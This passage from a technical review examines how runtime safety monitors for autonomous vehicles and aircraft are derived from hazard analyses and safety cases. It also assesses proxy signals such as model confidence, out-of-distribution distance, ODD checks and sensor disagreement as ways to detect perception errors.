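The high scores also depend on the length of the period being judged. When the team judged longer stretches of each run instead of individual five-minute readings, the false alarm rate rose from about 1 per cent or less to 12 per cent in one simulator and 10 per cent in the other. A patient who wears the device every night would probably care more about the higher figures.

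Zhou and colleagues assume that the glucose readings are correct or protected by other safeguards. They acknowledge that the monitor's performance "heavily relies on the accuracy and completeness" of the rules. Fitting can improve *β*₁, but it can't add a rule the analysts left out.

### When the component has learned its task

The properties for the braking system and the rules for the artificial pancreas refer to quantities the system can read, such as a status number or a glucose level. A pedestrian detector also belongs in the hazard analysis, but a readable quantity for it is much harder to find.

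*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) shows how a hazard becomes a requirement on a learned component. It covers development before release, but it also shows what remains for a monitor to check. The first step is to work out how the component could contribute to a hazard, taking the rest of the system into account. For example, the requirement on a pedestrian detector can be less strict if another sensor can also find pedestrians or a person supervises the system.

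In one example, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing. When the car is 50 metres away, its detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. This requirement describes the road and the people on it, but the detector is a neural network that receives an image and draws boxes around the pedestrians it finds. The developers therefore translate the requirement into a limit on the boxes, which may be no more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian.

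They then refine it into requirements that they can test:

- the detector must locate the pedestrian to within 5 pixels of the actual position;
- it must identify whether a person is present with an accuracy of at least 0.93;
- it must work across the range of lighting conditions expected in service;
- it must identify people whatever their pose.

Each step makes the requirement easier to test but moves it further from the harm. Hawkins and colleagues point out that developers cannot measure risk directly on a model, so they have to use measures such as accuracy. These treat errors alike even when the consequences differ. A car that misreads a 40 mph sign as 30 mph drives too slowly, while one that misreads it as 70 mph may kill someone, yet each misreading counts as one error. Similarly, a detector could reach an accuracy of 0.93 and still miss most of the people who step out from behind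 parked vans, if such cases are rare in the test data.

Hawkins and colleagues also describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend the component to do and what the written requirements specify. A human driver knows without being told that a person in a wheelchair or a child in a fancy-dress costume counts as a pedestrian. Developers often rely on the training data to cover such cases, but this works poorly for rare events, which have few examples in the data and may not appear in the requirements.

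Of the four requirements, only the one about lighting is easy to turn into a monitor, which would check brightness. Checking the other three requires ground truth about who was there, where they were and what pose they were in.

STPA runs into the same obstacle. An analyst can easily write the loss scenario: the detector fails to recognise a pedestrian, the braking controller therefore assumes that the road is clear, and the car does not brake. The matching property would be:

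If a pedestrian is in the car's path, the detector reports a pedestrian.

The car can check properties for the braking system, such as "if deceleration exceeds *D*_safe, the status is not zero", because it can measure its deceleration. It cannot check this similar property if its only information about the pedestrian comes from the detector that has just failed. No property over the car's internal signals can express the failure, because this is another case in which a safe and an unsafe state look identical. The braking status is zero, the throttle is on and the messages arrive on time, just as on an empty road. The check on time to collision also finds nothing wrong, because the car calculates that time only for detected objects.

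The controller constraint in the braking example hides this problem. It requires the controller to brake when it "detects an imminent collision", so a controller that fails to detect the collision still satisfies the constraint.

The detector's own confidence score does not fill the gap, because a learned model can be wrong even when it reports 99 per cent confidence, as *Towards safety monitoring of ML-based perception tasks of autonomous systems* warns. Two of SMOF's developers, Guiochet and Waeselynck, later worked on this problem with Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues. Their survey of monitors for learned perception, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), notes that using a learned model's predictions in safety-critical systems raises new dependability challenges.

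The hazard analysis is still useful because it identifies the missing information. An engineer who cannot write the property with the existing signals can add an independent sensor, restrict the car to conditions in which the detector performed well, or have people review recordings, as the operator of the driverless fleet does.

### Causes and hazards that the analysis missed

Critics can object that a monitor derived from a hazard analysis inherits its omissions.

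Gautham and colleagues have a partial answer. When a fault goes undetected where it starts, its effects often spread, and a monitor elsewhere may detect them. In the flooding attack, the functional monitor at the braking controller would have raised an alarm even without the network monitor. The functional monitor checks only whether the car is slowing down when it needs to, so it would react the same way if a loose cable or a software bug had caused the delay, even if the analysts had never considered those causes. Zhou and colleagues rely on the same principle when they check the command to the insulin pump regardless of what caused it.

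This is a good reason to place some monitors close to the final command, where many causes lead to the same few dangerous actions. But an alarm there comes later and leaves less time to respond. The effects also do not always reach another monitor. When Gautham and colleagues corrupted the braking status, the other two monitors detected nothing, so if the analysts had overlooked that cause, neither monitor would have raised an alarm as the car came too close to the object. Two reported tests are too few to show how often another monitor will detect the effects of a cause the analysts overlooked.

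A missed pedestrian is a harder case because the error spreads through the system but looks normal everywhere. Adding more monitors to the same chain of signals would not help, even at every level.

Monitors at several levels also do not help if the analysts missed the hazard. Suppose a car brakes for a pedestrian and stops on a railway crossing. It has kept a safe distance, released the throttle and updated its braking status, so all the properties hold, but a train may hit it. No property covers where the car stops, because the analysts considered only collisions with objects ahead.

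To find such a hazard, someone has to revisit the analysis with new information. Gautham and colleagues revise their constraints after injecting faults, and Hawkins and colleagues require developers to report newly discovered failure modes of a learned model to the team responsible for the whole system. Operators can also supply new information from incidents and near misses.

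## How does a safety case yield monitoring requirements?

Engineers can derive monitoring requirements from the safety case as well as from a hazard analysis. The safety case records why the developers believe the system is safe, so engineers can ask which of those reasons could stop being true. The University of York's *Monitoring RAS operation*, part of its guidance on robotic and autonomous systems, states that somebody needs to monitor any assumption that must hold for the system to count as safe and that may stop holding in service. Its example is a visual sensor that needs a minimum level of light. If the safety case for the driverless fleet assumes enough light for the cameras, something has to measure the light.

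Most assumptions are harder to spot than that one. Much of a safety case concerns test reports, design reviews and development processes, which no sensor on the car measures. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy turn the principle into a procedure for finding the less obvious assumptions. They complain that engineers currently choose monitors by judgement alone, or monitor whatever data they happen to have.

### Arguing against the safety case

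The procedure begins with a finished safety case, drawn as a tree of claims and evidence. In the example, the top claim is that a car's object detector meets one safety requirement, and two branches support it. The testing branch contains the claims that the detector passed the relevant tests, that the test cases cover the conditions in which the car will operate, and that the test platform is close enough to the real vehicle. The development branch includes claims that the design decisions were appropriate and that a design review found no hazardous errors.

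For each claim, statement of context and item of evidence in the tree, the analyst asks what could foreseeably happen in service to defeat it. The answer is a *challenge claim*, which would undermine the argument if it became true. For the claim about the test platform, the challenge is that someone has changed the vehicle since release. The analyst then names the counter-evidence that would show this, here a vehicle change report. Finally, the analyst writes down what to monitor, the criterion for judging it, and the trigger.

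The table shows three of the nine monitors that Hawkins and Ryan Conmy derive in this way, and the reason for trust that each one protects.

| Reason for trusting the detector | What would defeat it | What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| It meets its safety requirement | It performs worse on the road than the requirement allows | Missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles across the fleet | More than 10 per cent above the rate in testing |
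| The test cases cover the operating conditions | The car meets conditions that the developers did not predict | Light levels, surfaces and colours in the camera images | Images outside the test distribution |
| A sound process produced the software | The car runs different software | Version number of the detection software | A version that nobody approved |

The count of missed pedestrians challenges the top claim directly, although Hawkins and Ryan Conmy give no statistical basis for the 10 per cent margin.

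The image monitor can raise an alarm before the detector has missed anyone, such as when a fleet tested only in daylight starts to drive at dusk. What it catches depends on which image features the engineers measure. Measuring light levels and colours would reveal dusk, but not the riders of electric unicycles, who look like ordinary pedestrians.

An unapproved software version sets off the trigger even though it may well be better than the approved one. The tests and reviews in the safety case all concern a program that the car no longer runs, so the developers have no argument that the new version is safe until somebody has examined the changes.

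### From an alarm to a decision

Suppose the fleet's rate of missed pedestrians is 15 per cent higher than in testing. The operator carries out an impact assessment, starting with the branches of the safety case that refer to the trigger. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy would have investigators consider unfamiliar streets and a badly chosen trigger as possible explanations. Investigators would also consider whether the tests or the design evidence made the detector look better than it is, and whether a component it relies on, such as the camera, performs worse than planned.

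The investigators also have to find out whether the problem affects the whole fleet or only some cars, such as those in one district. If the camera is at fault, they need to check every other claim that relies on it, including claims in branches unrelated to pedestrians.

The operator can then rebut the challenge or act on it. A rebuttal may rest on evidence that other sensors compensate, that no significant incidents have occurred, or that the readings came from a single case in unusual conditions that are unlikely to return. Whoever makes the rebuttal adds it to the safety case next to the challenge.

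If the operator has no rebuttal, it has to restrict the fleet or, in an extreme case, ground it. A restriction also means narrowing the top claim of the safety case, for example from "the cars are safe in the city" to "the cars are safe in the city below 30 km/h", until the operator has fixed the problem and updated the argument again.

A clean accident record is weak support for a rebuttal, though. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes *practical drift*, in which a system gradually loses its safety margins as people adjust it to improve the service. No accident follows the first adjustment, so the next one seems harmless too, and the record stays clean while the risk grows. An operator who relies on other sensors should therefore have to show that those sensors detected the pedestrians the camera missed.

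### Indicators that can prove a claim false

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, links measurements to the safety case through its central measure, the *safety performance indicator* (SPI). *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a metric that someone actually measures, a threshold, and a claim in the safety case that counts as false when the metric crosses the threshold.

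A metric without a threshold or a claim is an ordinary performance indicator. Passengers like smooth cornering, for example, and jerky steering might go along with more crashes, but a measure of smoothness has no bearing on the safety argument unless the safety case relies on it. Even a metric that obviously concerns safety may not be a safety performance indicator (SPI). If one camera misses 1 per cent of objects, nobody can tell whether that is good enough without knowing what the other sensors detect and where the car drives. The safety case has to supply that context, and with it the threshold.

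SPIs can reveal a problem even when nobody has been hurt. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the example of a car that must not collide with pedestrians. A supporting claim is that it keeps at least one metre away from them. If the car passes someone at 60 centimetres without hitting them, the main claim has held but the supporting claim has failed. The developers argued that the car would avoid collisions because it keeps its distance, so it must have avoided this one for some other reason, and they don't know what that reason is or how long it will last.

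If one car keeps breaking the one-metre rule, its sensors may be dirty or faulty. If the whole fleet breaks it too often, the fault is more likely to lie in the design or the safety case. Some SPIs make sense only for a fleet. For example, Koopman and Kane describe a safety case that allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. A single incident may be the one the developers allowed for, so only the fleet's history can show whether there are too many. No individual car could do anything useful with this SPI, which is why they say an SPI is not quite the same as a safety monitor. They seem to mean a monitor that can shut the vehicle down. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy use the term more widely, and in their sense the people who compile the fleet's history are also a monitor.

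Collisions are a *lagging* indicator because they record harm that has already happened. A *leading* indicator, such as the number of pedestrians that a single sensor fails to detect, is meant to warn of harm before it happens. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone, according to Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. It also strongly recommends comparing the predictions of leading indicators with what later happens, which is sensible because those predictions rest on assumptions about what precedes an accident, and the assumptions may be wrong.

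Koopman and Kane hold that a violated SPI means the claim is false. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy treat a trigger as a reason to investigate and allow the operator to rebut it. The two views are compatible if the developers word the claim carefully. In the earlier SMIRK example, the detector missed 4 per cent of pedestrians in testing, the permitted rate was 7 per cent and the trigger was set at 4.4 per cent. A reliably measured miss rate of 5 per cent on the road would disprove the claim that the detector performs about as well there as it did in testing, but not the claim that it misses at most 7 per cent. An operator who attaches the trigger to the second claim will either raise a false alarm or get used to explaining violations away.

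A satisfied SPI proves much less than a violated one. Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can be false while its SPI still holds. Suppose children make up 5 per cent of the pedestrians the fleet meets, and the detector's miss rate for them doubles from 4 to 8 per cent. The overall miss rate rises only from 4 to 4.2 per cent, which is half the increase needed to set off the trigger, so the SPI still holds.

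### Confidence that changes in service

An SPI gives a yes-or-no result, but some researchers would rather calculate how much each new observation should raise or lower confidence in the safety case. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Asaadi, Denney and colleagues, 2020) proposed a framework for doing this for autonomous systems with learned components. In a *dynamic assurance case*, measurements made during operation update the confidence in stated properties of the system. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), the same group intends these figures for the crew who monitor the system's safety.

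Denney and Pai, two members of that group, later worked through an example with illustrative numbers. An aircraft steers itself along the centreline of a wet runway at dusk, using a neural network that estimates its position from camera images. If the network can no longer be trusted, for instance because the runway markings are obscured, a safeguard is supposed to disengage it. The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, so its estimated reliability is 0.75.

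The operator now wants aircraft to clear the runway faster and lets the network stay in control for longer before the safeguard acts. Over the next ten taxi runs, the safeguard fails its original requirement four times. Adding these runs to the tests gives

(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) ≈ 0.71.

Denney and Pai enter this figure into a model of how an aircraft can leave the side of the runway, and raise the estimate of how often the markings are obscured. The probability of leaving the runway increases from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, about one and a half times the approved level but still in the same risk category. If the operator also relaxes the emergency braking, the probability reaches 24 in 100,000, which is fifteen times the approved level and above the permitted maximum. The risk can reach this level before any aircraft has left the runway.

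This addresses a weakness in the methods described so far. Denney and Pai object that monitoring based on the argument alone shows which parts of a safety case may have failed, but not how much the risk has changed. An operator deciding whether to limit speed or ground the fleet needs to know both.

The update may overstate the safeguard's reliability, though, because it counts the six runs without a failure as successes. The estimate for obscured markings assumes that the markings were visible in those six runs, so those runs probably didn't test the safeguard. The safeguard failed in all four runs that did test it, and counting only those four lowers the estimate for the safeguard to 24/36, or about 0.67.

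With this kind of averaging, a few failures hardly change the result when a detector has thousands of past successes, even if those failures are the first sign that something has changed. The method in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid this. It raises confidence slowly while an SPI holds and cuts it immediately after a violation.

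They tried it on a detector of traffic cones at roadworks, which had found 2,334 cones in testing and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.66 per cent. In a driving simulator, the monitor looks at ten camera frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. With *r* good frames and *s* violations, the monitor calculates

- belief that the SPI holds: *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2);
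- disbelief: *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2);
- uncertainty: 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

Eight good frames and two violations give a belief of 0.67, with disbelief and uncertainty at 0.17 each. Ten good frames give a belief of 0.83 and no disbelief, but uncertainty is still 0.17 because ten frames are not many. The method then combines the result with the existing confidence in the claim, and any violation moves some of the belief in the claim to disbelief. In the simulations, confidence fell when the detector missed cones, then recovered slowly. The claim remained uncertain after a short drive at night, which is the right result when there is little evidence.

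The monitor could count missed cones only because the simulator knew where all the cones were. Its threshold is also so loose that a detector missing four cones out of ten in every frame would never violate it, and confidence in a claim that rests on a 95.66 per cent detection rate would keep rising. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds may need extensive tuning. Until they are tuned, a confidence figure that changes every few seconds can look much more informative than it is.

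### How far to trust the method

The clearest advantage of working from the safety case is that every monitor has a traceable reason. An engineer who wonders why the fleet reports its software version can find the claim that depends on it. If a manager wants to remove a monitor to save money, someone can point to the claim it protects. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy also argue that these links help to justify the set of monitors as sufficient, but this is true only to the extent that the safety case is complete.

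Safety cases often contain incomplete, inconsistent or unsound arguments, according to *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025). If the developers of the fleet never wrote down that pedestrians move at walking pace, the analyst has no claim to challenge and will again miss the unicycles. The taxonomy sorts *defeaters* (reasons to doubt a safety case) collected from published cases, and an analyst could use it as a source of prompts. *Defeater Cards* (2026) provides a form for recording each defeater, with fields for when it emerges, how to detect it and what risk remains. Somebody still has to identify each defeater, but the form makes it harder to lose track of afterwards.

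The word "foreseeably" also leaves a lot to the analyst's judgement. Two analysts may disagree, for example, about whether widespread use of electric unicycles in a city was foreseeable. The method helps by replacing the broad question of what to monitor on this car with many narrow ones, such as what could make this test report misleading. The narrow questions still require judgement, but they are easier to answer well, and a reviewer can check the answers one by one.

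Ratiu and colleagues address this by applying the method to itself. They wrote out the argument for relying on SPIs, looked for ways to defeat it, and proposed *meta-SPIs* to detect when it is defeated. One reports any loss that occurs without a violation of a lower-level SPI, which means the indicators gave no warning. Another reports when an SPI is violated again before staff have finished analysing the previous violation, a sign that the team can't keep up. A third reports when violations continue after the operator has responded, so the response evidently did not work.

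The first meta-SPI measures how much the analysts failed to foresee, but only after a loss. A related one is more useful because it can be triggered by a near miss. It applies when a high-level claim fails and monitoring of the claims below it gave no warning. Ratiu and colleagues say their set is incomplete, and they had not yet validated it.

There is little evidence that the whole approach works. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy illustrate their method with a simplified example and leave its evaluation to later case studies by independent engineers and to observation in service. Related work since then has mostly produced more frameworks. *A Dynamic Assurance Framework for an Autonomous Survey Drone* (Ryan, Shahbeigi and colleagues, 2024) relies on calculating the probability of events in a model of the system. *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (Sljivo, Mavridou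 and colleagues at NASA, 2024) proposes connecting the safety case to the software operators use to supervise a vehicle remotely. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) aims to combine mathematical checks before release, monitoring in service and later updates in one process.

Deriving monitoring requirements from a safety case plausibly finds more than judgement alone, but nobody appears to have published a convincing trial of this. In such a trial, two teams would choose monitors for the same system, one working from the safety case and the other from experience, and researchers would compare what the monitors catch in service.

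### What each route misses

Suppose the developers discover that many labels in their test data were wrong. The car gives the same commands as before, so a monitor derived from a hazard analysis such as STPA, which identifies unsafe commands and their causes, would detect nothing. But the test data no longer supports the claim that the detector misses at most 7 per cent of pedestrians. An analyst who works from the safety case will probably have anticipated this, because the test report is one of the items to challenge. The same applies to a software update or a camera that is overdue for calibration. These events may never produce a dangerous command, but they remove the grounds that the safety case gives for expecting safe ones.

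Hazard analysis is better at finding dangers that arise between components. Bloomfield and Rushby note that complex systems often fail because of unexpected interactions among parts that all work correctly, and name STPA as a method for uncovering these interactions. Suppose the detector may take up to a tenth of a second to process an image and the communication line up to two tenths to deliver the result, while the braking controller assumes that its data are never more than two tenths of a second old. The car can then brake too late even if each component meets its own requirement. If the safety case treats the components one at a time, the analyst may find every claim sound. In STPA, the analyst has to ask what happens if the braking command comes late, and that question reveals the delay.

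The division is not strict. An STPA analyst who includes the garage and the software team in the diagram of who controls what may also find the overdue calibration. Bloomfield and Rushby cite work by Jatho and colleagues, who applied STPA to a system that monitors drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice. In both cases they found previously unrecognised hazards in the surrounding organisation. Conversely, a safety case normally relies on a hazard analysis as evidence, so a newly discovered hazard is counter-evidence too. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy warn that such counter-evidence can affect much more of the safety case than the branches that mention a particular trigger.

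It therefore makes sense to use both, starting with the hazard analysis because it determines what the safety case has to argue. The analyst can then challenge each part of the safety case, including the hazard analysis. For the fleet, both methods require a count of the pedestrians the detector missed, but neither shows how to get one on a real road, where there is no record of which pedestrians were present.

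## What can be observed when the right answer is not known?

An operator who cannot directly count the pedestrians the detector misses has to rely on proxy signals, which are quantities that the car or the operator can measure and that should change when the detector makes more mistakes. They include the model's confidence, an image's distance from the training data, whether conditions fall within the operational design domain (ODD), disagreement between sensors or models, the consistency of outputs over time, and labels that arrive late. Each signal relies on an assumption about how it relates to errors, and misses the errors for which that assumption fails.

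### The model's own confidence

The cheapest signal comes from the detector itself. A network that classifies images produces a raw score for each class, and a function called *softmax* turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If *z*ₖ is the raw score for class *k*, then

*p*ₖ = *e*^(*z*ₖ) / (sum of *e*^(*z*ⱼ) over all classes *j*).

The largest of these numbers, the *maximum softmax probability*, is the confidence score. A monitor raises an alarm when this score falls below a threshold.

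Suppose a network sorts part of an image into pedestrian, cyclist or background, with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0.1. Softmax turns these into 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The confidence is 0.66, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.9 raises an alarm. For another part of the image, the raw scores are 1, 0 and 6. The network classifies it as background with a confidence of 0.99, and the monitor raises no alarm. If a woman in a dark coat is standing there in front of a dark hedge, the network has missed her. The confidence is calculated from the network's scores alone, without checking what was there, so it is useful only if it tends to be lower when the network is wrong.

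Softmax also discards the overall level of the raw scores. Subtracting 8 from each of the last three raw scores gives −7, −8 and −2, and the confidence is still 0.99, although every score is now low, as might happen with an object unlike anything in the training data. The *energy score*, the logarithm of the sum of all the *e*^(*z*ⱼ), does reflect this change, falling from 6.0 to −2.0. But it does not help with the woman in the dark coat, because the raw score for background was high.

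### Distance from the training data

A monitor can also ignore the network's answer and measure how unusual the input is. The *Mahalanobis distance* does this in units of normal variation. If *x* is a list of measurements, *μ* their average in the training data, and *Σ* the covariance matrix, which records how much the measurements vary and how they vary together, then

*D* = √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)).

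With only two measurements, say brightness and contrast, the formula becomes simpler. Let *a* and *b* be the number of standard deviations by which each differs from its average, and *r* the correlation between them. Then

*D*² = (*a*² − 2*rab* + *b*²) / (1 − *r*²).

Suppose bright training images usually had strong contrast, with a correlation of *r* = 0.8. An image one standard deviation above average on both measurements has *D*² = 0.4/0.36, so *D* is about 1.1. An equally bright image whose contrast is one standard deviation below average has *D*² = 3.6/0.36 = 10, so *D* is about 3.2. Each of its readings is ordinary on its own, but the combination is rare. Low sun shining through a dirty lens might produce it. A threshold of 3 would flag only the second image.

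Brightness and contrast describe an image crudely, so researchers usually use values inside the network to calculate how far an image is from the training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) uses values from the last layer before the classification. A company that buys its detector may have no access to that layer. The method can also miss unusual images, because if the network has learned to ignore whatever makes an image different, its internal values will look normal.

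The larger assumption is that a network performs well on inputs like its training data and badly on others.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

An input is *out of distribution* if it does not come from the same distribution as the training data. Guérin and colleagues argue that monitors should instead look for inputs on which the network being monitored gives a wrong answer, which they call *out of model scope*.

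One of their examples shows how far the two can differ. A network that sorts photographs into ten classes was right on 93.7 per cent of ordinary test images. When the team brightened the images by a factor of three, it was right on 55.2 per cent. For 1,000 images of each kind, this gives four combinations:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar (ordinary image) | 937 | 63 |
| Unfamiliar (brightened image) | 552 | 448 |

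A monitor that detected every brightened image would reject all 1,000 of them. It would stop 448 of the 511 errors, or 88 per cent, but also discard 552 correct answers. In a car, rejecting those correct answers could mean slowing down for no reason. The 63 errors on familiar images are more dangerous because the monitor would not flag them.

The 88 per cent figure is high only because half the images are unfamiliar. If only one image in 100 is brightened, 10,000 images contain about 624 errors on familiar images and 45 on unfamiliar ones. The same perfect monitor would stop those 45, or 7 per cent of the errors. A fleet that mostly drives in the conditions its developers trained for is probably closer to this case.

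The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images is also unclear. The network was still right on 80.4 per cent of images after their brightness was doubled, and nothing about the images determines whether they still count as familiar. Guérin and colleagues cite research showing that even ordinary test images almost never lie within the range spanned by the training images, because images have so many dimensions.

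To find out how much this matters, the team combined 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two network designs, making 54 test scenarios. Some sets contained classes the network had never learned, some contained blurred, brightened or pixelated images, and others contained images deliberately altered to cause errors. The team first used the known labels to simulate a perfect out-of-distribution monitor. New classes should be the easiest case for this monitor because the network gets every such image wrong, but the median share of errors caught was still below 93 per cent because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. The results were worse for altered images and attacks.

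They then compared six real monitors, including maximum softmax probability, the energy score and the Mahalanobis distance. The ranking depended on whether they judged the monitors on catching errors or on recognising unfamiliar images. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the network's internal values for the training images, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at recognising unfamiliar images. A manufacturer that chooses a monitor by its out-of-distribution score may therefore choose the wrong one.

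The study also found that leaving out training images the network misclassified improved the monitor slightly. One network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these tended to lie far from the rest of their class, which stretched the boxes. Without such images, a basic version of Outside-the-Box caught 77 per cent of errors on average instead of 75, with almost no loss of precision.

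None of these tests involved driving. For the five monitors that needed a threshold, the team also chose the threshold that worked best on the test data, which an operator without labels could not do. The monitors would probably perform worse in service.

### Conditions inside and outside the ODD

A monitor for ODD membership checks whether measured conditions, such as light, rain and speed, are within the limits the system was designed for. It assumes that the car can measure those conditions and that the detector works well whenever they are within the limits. The second assumption fails if the detector misses a child in a fancy-dress costume on a clear day, when all the measured conditions are within their limits.

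Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the check also needs assurance. They suggest dividing the ODD into *micro-ODDs*, each with a suitable conventionally engineered backup. In dense traffic the backup might be forward radar with emergency braking, and on a motorway it might be longer-range cameras and a system that reduces speed. Recognising which micro-ODD applies seems much easier than recognising every pedestrian, and might not need a learned component.

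Somebody still has to set the limits, and *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) derives them from a hazard analysis of a car that parks itself. It traces the hazard of failing to detect an object back to conditions such as rain, fog, poor light and high speed, and divides each condition into bands. For example, rain counts as heavy from 0.77 centimetres an hour, and the densest fog reduces visibility to less than 60 metres. The paper then refines the limits with decision trees, which learn rules from simulated drives.

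A person needs to check the learned rules because they can contradict each other. One published rule puts a car travelling faster than 43.79 km/h outside the ODD. Another, for the same range of light, fog and sun angle, puts a car travelling faster than 56.64 km/h inside it if the rain value is at most 1.84. A car travelling at 60 km/h in dry weather can satisfy both rules, which would place it both outside and inside the ODD.

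Another approach is to learn the whole boundary from records of past operation. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded condition as a point and calculate how close a new condition *x* is to it. If *D*ᵢ is the Mahalanobis distance from point *i*, the closeness is *e*^(−*D*ᵢ²/2). They combine the values for all the points into an *affinity*:

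*α*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *e*^(−*D*₁²/2)) × (1 − *e*^(−*D*₂²/2)) × …

A condition at distance 1 from one point and 2 from another has closeness values of 0.61 and 0.14, so its affinity is about 0.66. The team uses held-out data to set the threshold so that the boundary wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of conditions like those on record.

The method was tested on two experimental systems for avoiding collisions between aircraft, one using vertical manoeuvres and the other horizontal ones. There were 622,110 recorded conditions for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one. Because the true operational design domain (ODD) was known, the learned boundary could be checked against a million artificial conditions. With the threshold set to exclude at most 10 per cent, more than 99 per cent of the conditions the method accepted belonged to the ODD. But it accepted only 59 per cent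 of the vertical system's valid conditions and 46 per cent of the horizontal system's. This was because the records did not cover large parts of the permitted range, where an aircraft would set off needless alarms.

Christensen and colleagues also compared their method with six established ones on artificial two-dimensional shapes. With 1,000 data points, it came within 0.016 of the best competitor on a scale from 0 to 1. Its main attraction is consistency rather than accuracy. It gives the same boundary whatever the order of the data, which makes the result easier to defend to a certification authority. The objection of Guérin and colleagues applies here too, because the comparison measured only how well each method recovered a boundary. A good score does not show that the system makes fewer errors inside the boundary.

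Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their boundary marks where data are dense, which does not mean that operation there is safe. If the fleet had driven at dusk for a year and had failed to detect pedestrians but hit none, dusk would still be well inside the learned ODD.

### Disagreement between sensors or models

If a car's lidar tracks an object where the camera's detector reports an empty road, at least one of them is wrong, and the car can detect the conflict without knowing which one is wrong. A monitor can compare two models in the same way, but this check depends on the models failing in different situations.

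Suppose each of two detectors misses 4 per cent of pedestrians, or 400 out of 10,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only 16 times. But some situations are hard to interpret, whatever the software. If 100 of the pedestrians are so hard to see that both detectors miss them, at least 100 people go unnoticed without the detectors disagreeing, over six times as many as independence would predict. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that combinations of diverse models are generally more reliable than single ones, but they see no feasible way to validate that the models' failures are independent.

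It also matters where the components are separate. A safety system may have its own software for choosing manoeuvres but take its list of nearby objects from the main system. If a pedestrian is missing from that list, both systems plan as if the pedestrian were not there. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving the safety system its own perception. This could be simpler than the main system's because it only has to detect that something is there so the vehicle can keep clear of it, without distinguishing a pedestrian from a cyclist.

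However, a backup system with simpler perception can disagree with the main system in ways that don't matter. In one example, the main system identifies a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, while the emergency backup registers an unknown obstruction and brakes hard.

### Outputs that contradict physics or one another

Some sets of outputs cannot all be true. If a detector places a pedestrian two metres further along the pavement than it did a tenth of a second earlier, the pedestrian would have to be moving at 72 km/h. A monitor can reject this pair of positions by applying a limit on how fast people can move, without needing the pedestrian's true position.

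The label of an object should also stay the same. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a woman walking with a bicycle in Arizona. In the sequence Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce, the car's sensors classified her as a vehicle 5.6 seconds before the impact, as "other" at 5.2 seconds and as a vehicle again at 4.2 seconds. The label then alternated between the two before changing to bicycle, unknown and bicycle again. Because of these changes, the software never worked out her path. A monitor triggered by two label changes within two seconds would have raised an alarm 4.2 seconds before the impact. But that trigger is easy to choose in hindsight, and it might go off constantly in ordinary traffic.

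A more general version of the check predicts what the sensors should register next and measures the error. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car ahead that disappears from the data. Because cars do not vanish, the system should consider that something undetected, such as a white lorry against a cloudy sky, has moved in front of the car.

These checks rely on errors being erratic, so they can miss steady ones. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, simulated an aircraft that uses a neural network to follow the centreline of a runway. In many runs, the aircraft instead followed an imaginary line parallel to the centreline and more than five metres from it. A check for smooth movement would probably have missed this error. Similarly, if the detector misses a pedestrian in every image, no label changes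 and no position jumps.

### Labels that arrive late

Sometimes the right answer becomes available after the output has been used. A car may report a clear road at 50 metres and then detect a pedestrian in the middle of the road at 15 metres. A person cannot walk into view that quickly, so software can label the earlier images as misses. Human reviewers can do the same with recordings, days or weeks later. The operator then calculates an error rate from the labelled cases.

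The delay matters because the fleet keeps driving. If the reviewers take two weeks, the hundred cars in the earlier example cover 140,000 miles before the operator learns of a fault that began on the first day.

The error rate is also accurate only if the labelled cases resemble the rest, and here they don't, much as with the lidar tracks in heavy rain. If the detector gets worse at noticing people in dark clothing at every distance, no later detection will label the ones it misses, and the calculated error rate may hardly change.

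### From a doubtful output to a dangerous situation

Most of these signals describe the learned component or its surroundings, but the operator wants to know whether the whole car is in danger. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance try to connect the signals to that danger using a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link. They base its structure on the hazard analysis. The network includes how well the training data cover the relevant situations, how the model performed in tests, the current conditions and the model's uncertainty.

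*Monte Carlo dropout* estimates how uncertain a neural network is by running it several times on the same image, randomly switching off some of its internal units each time. If the answers vary, the network is uncertain. But all the runs use the same trained network, so they can all give the same wrong answer.

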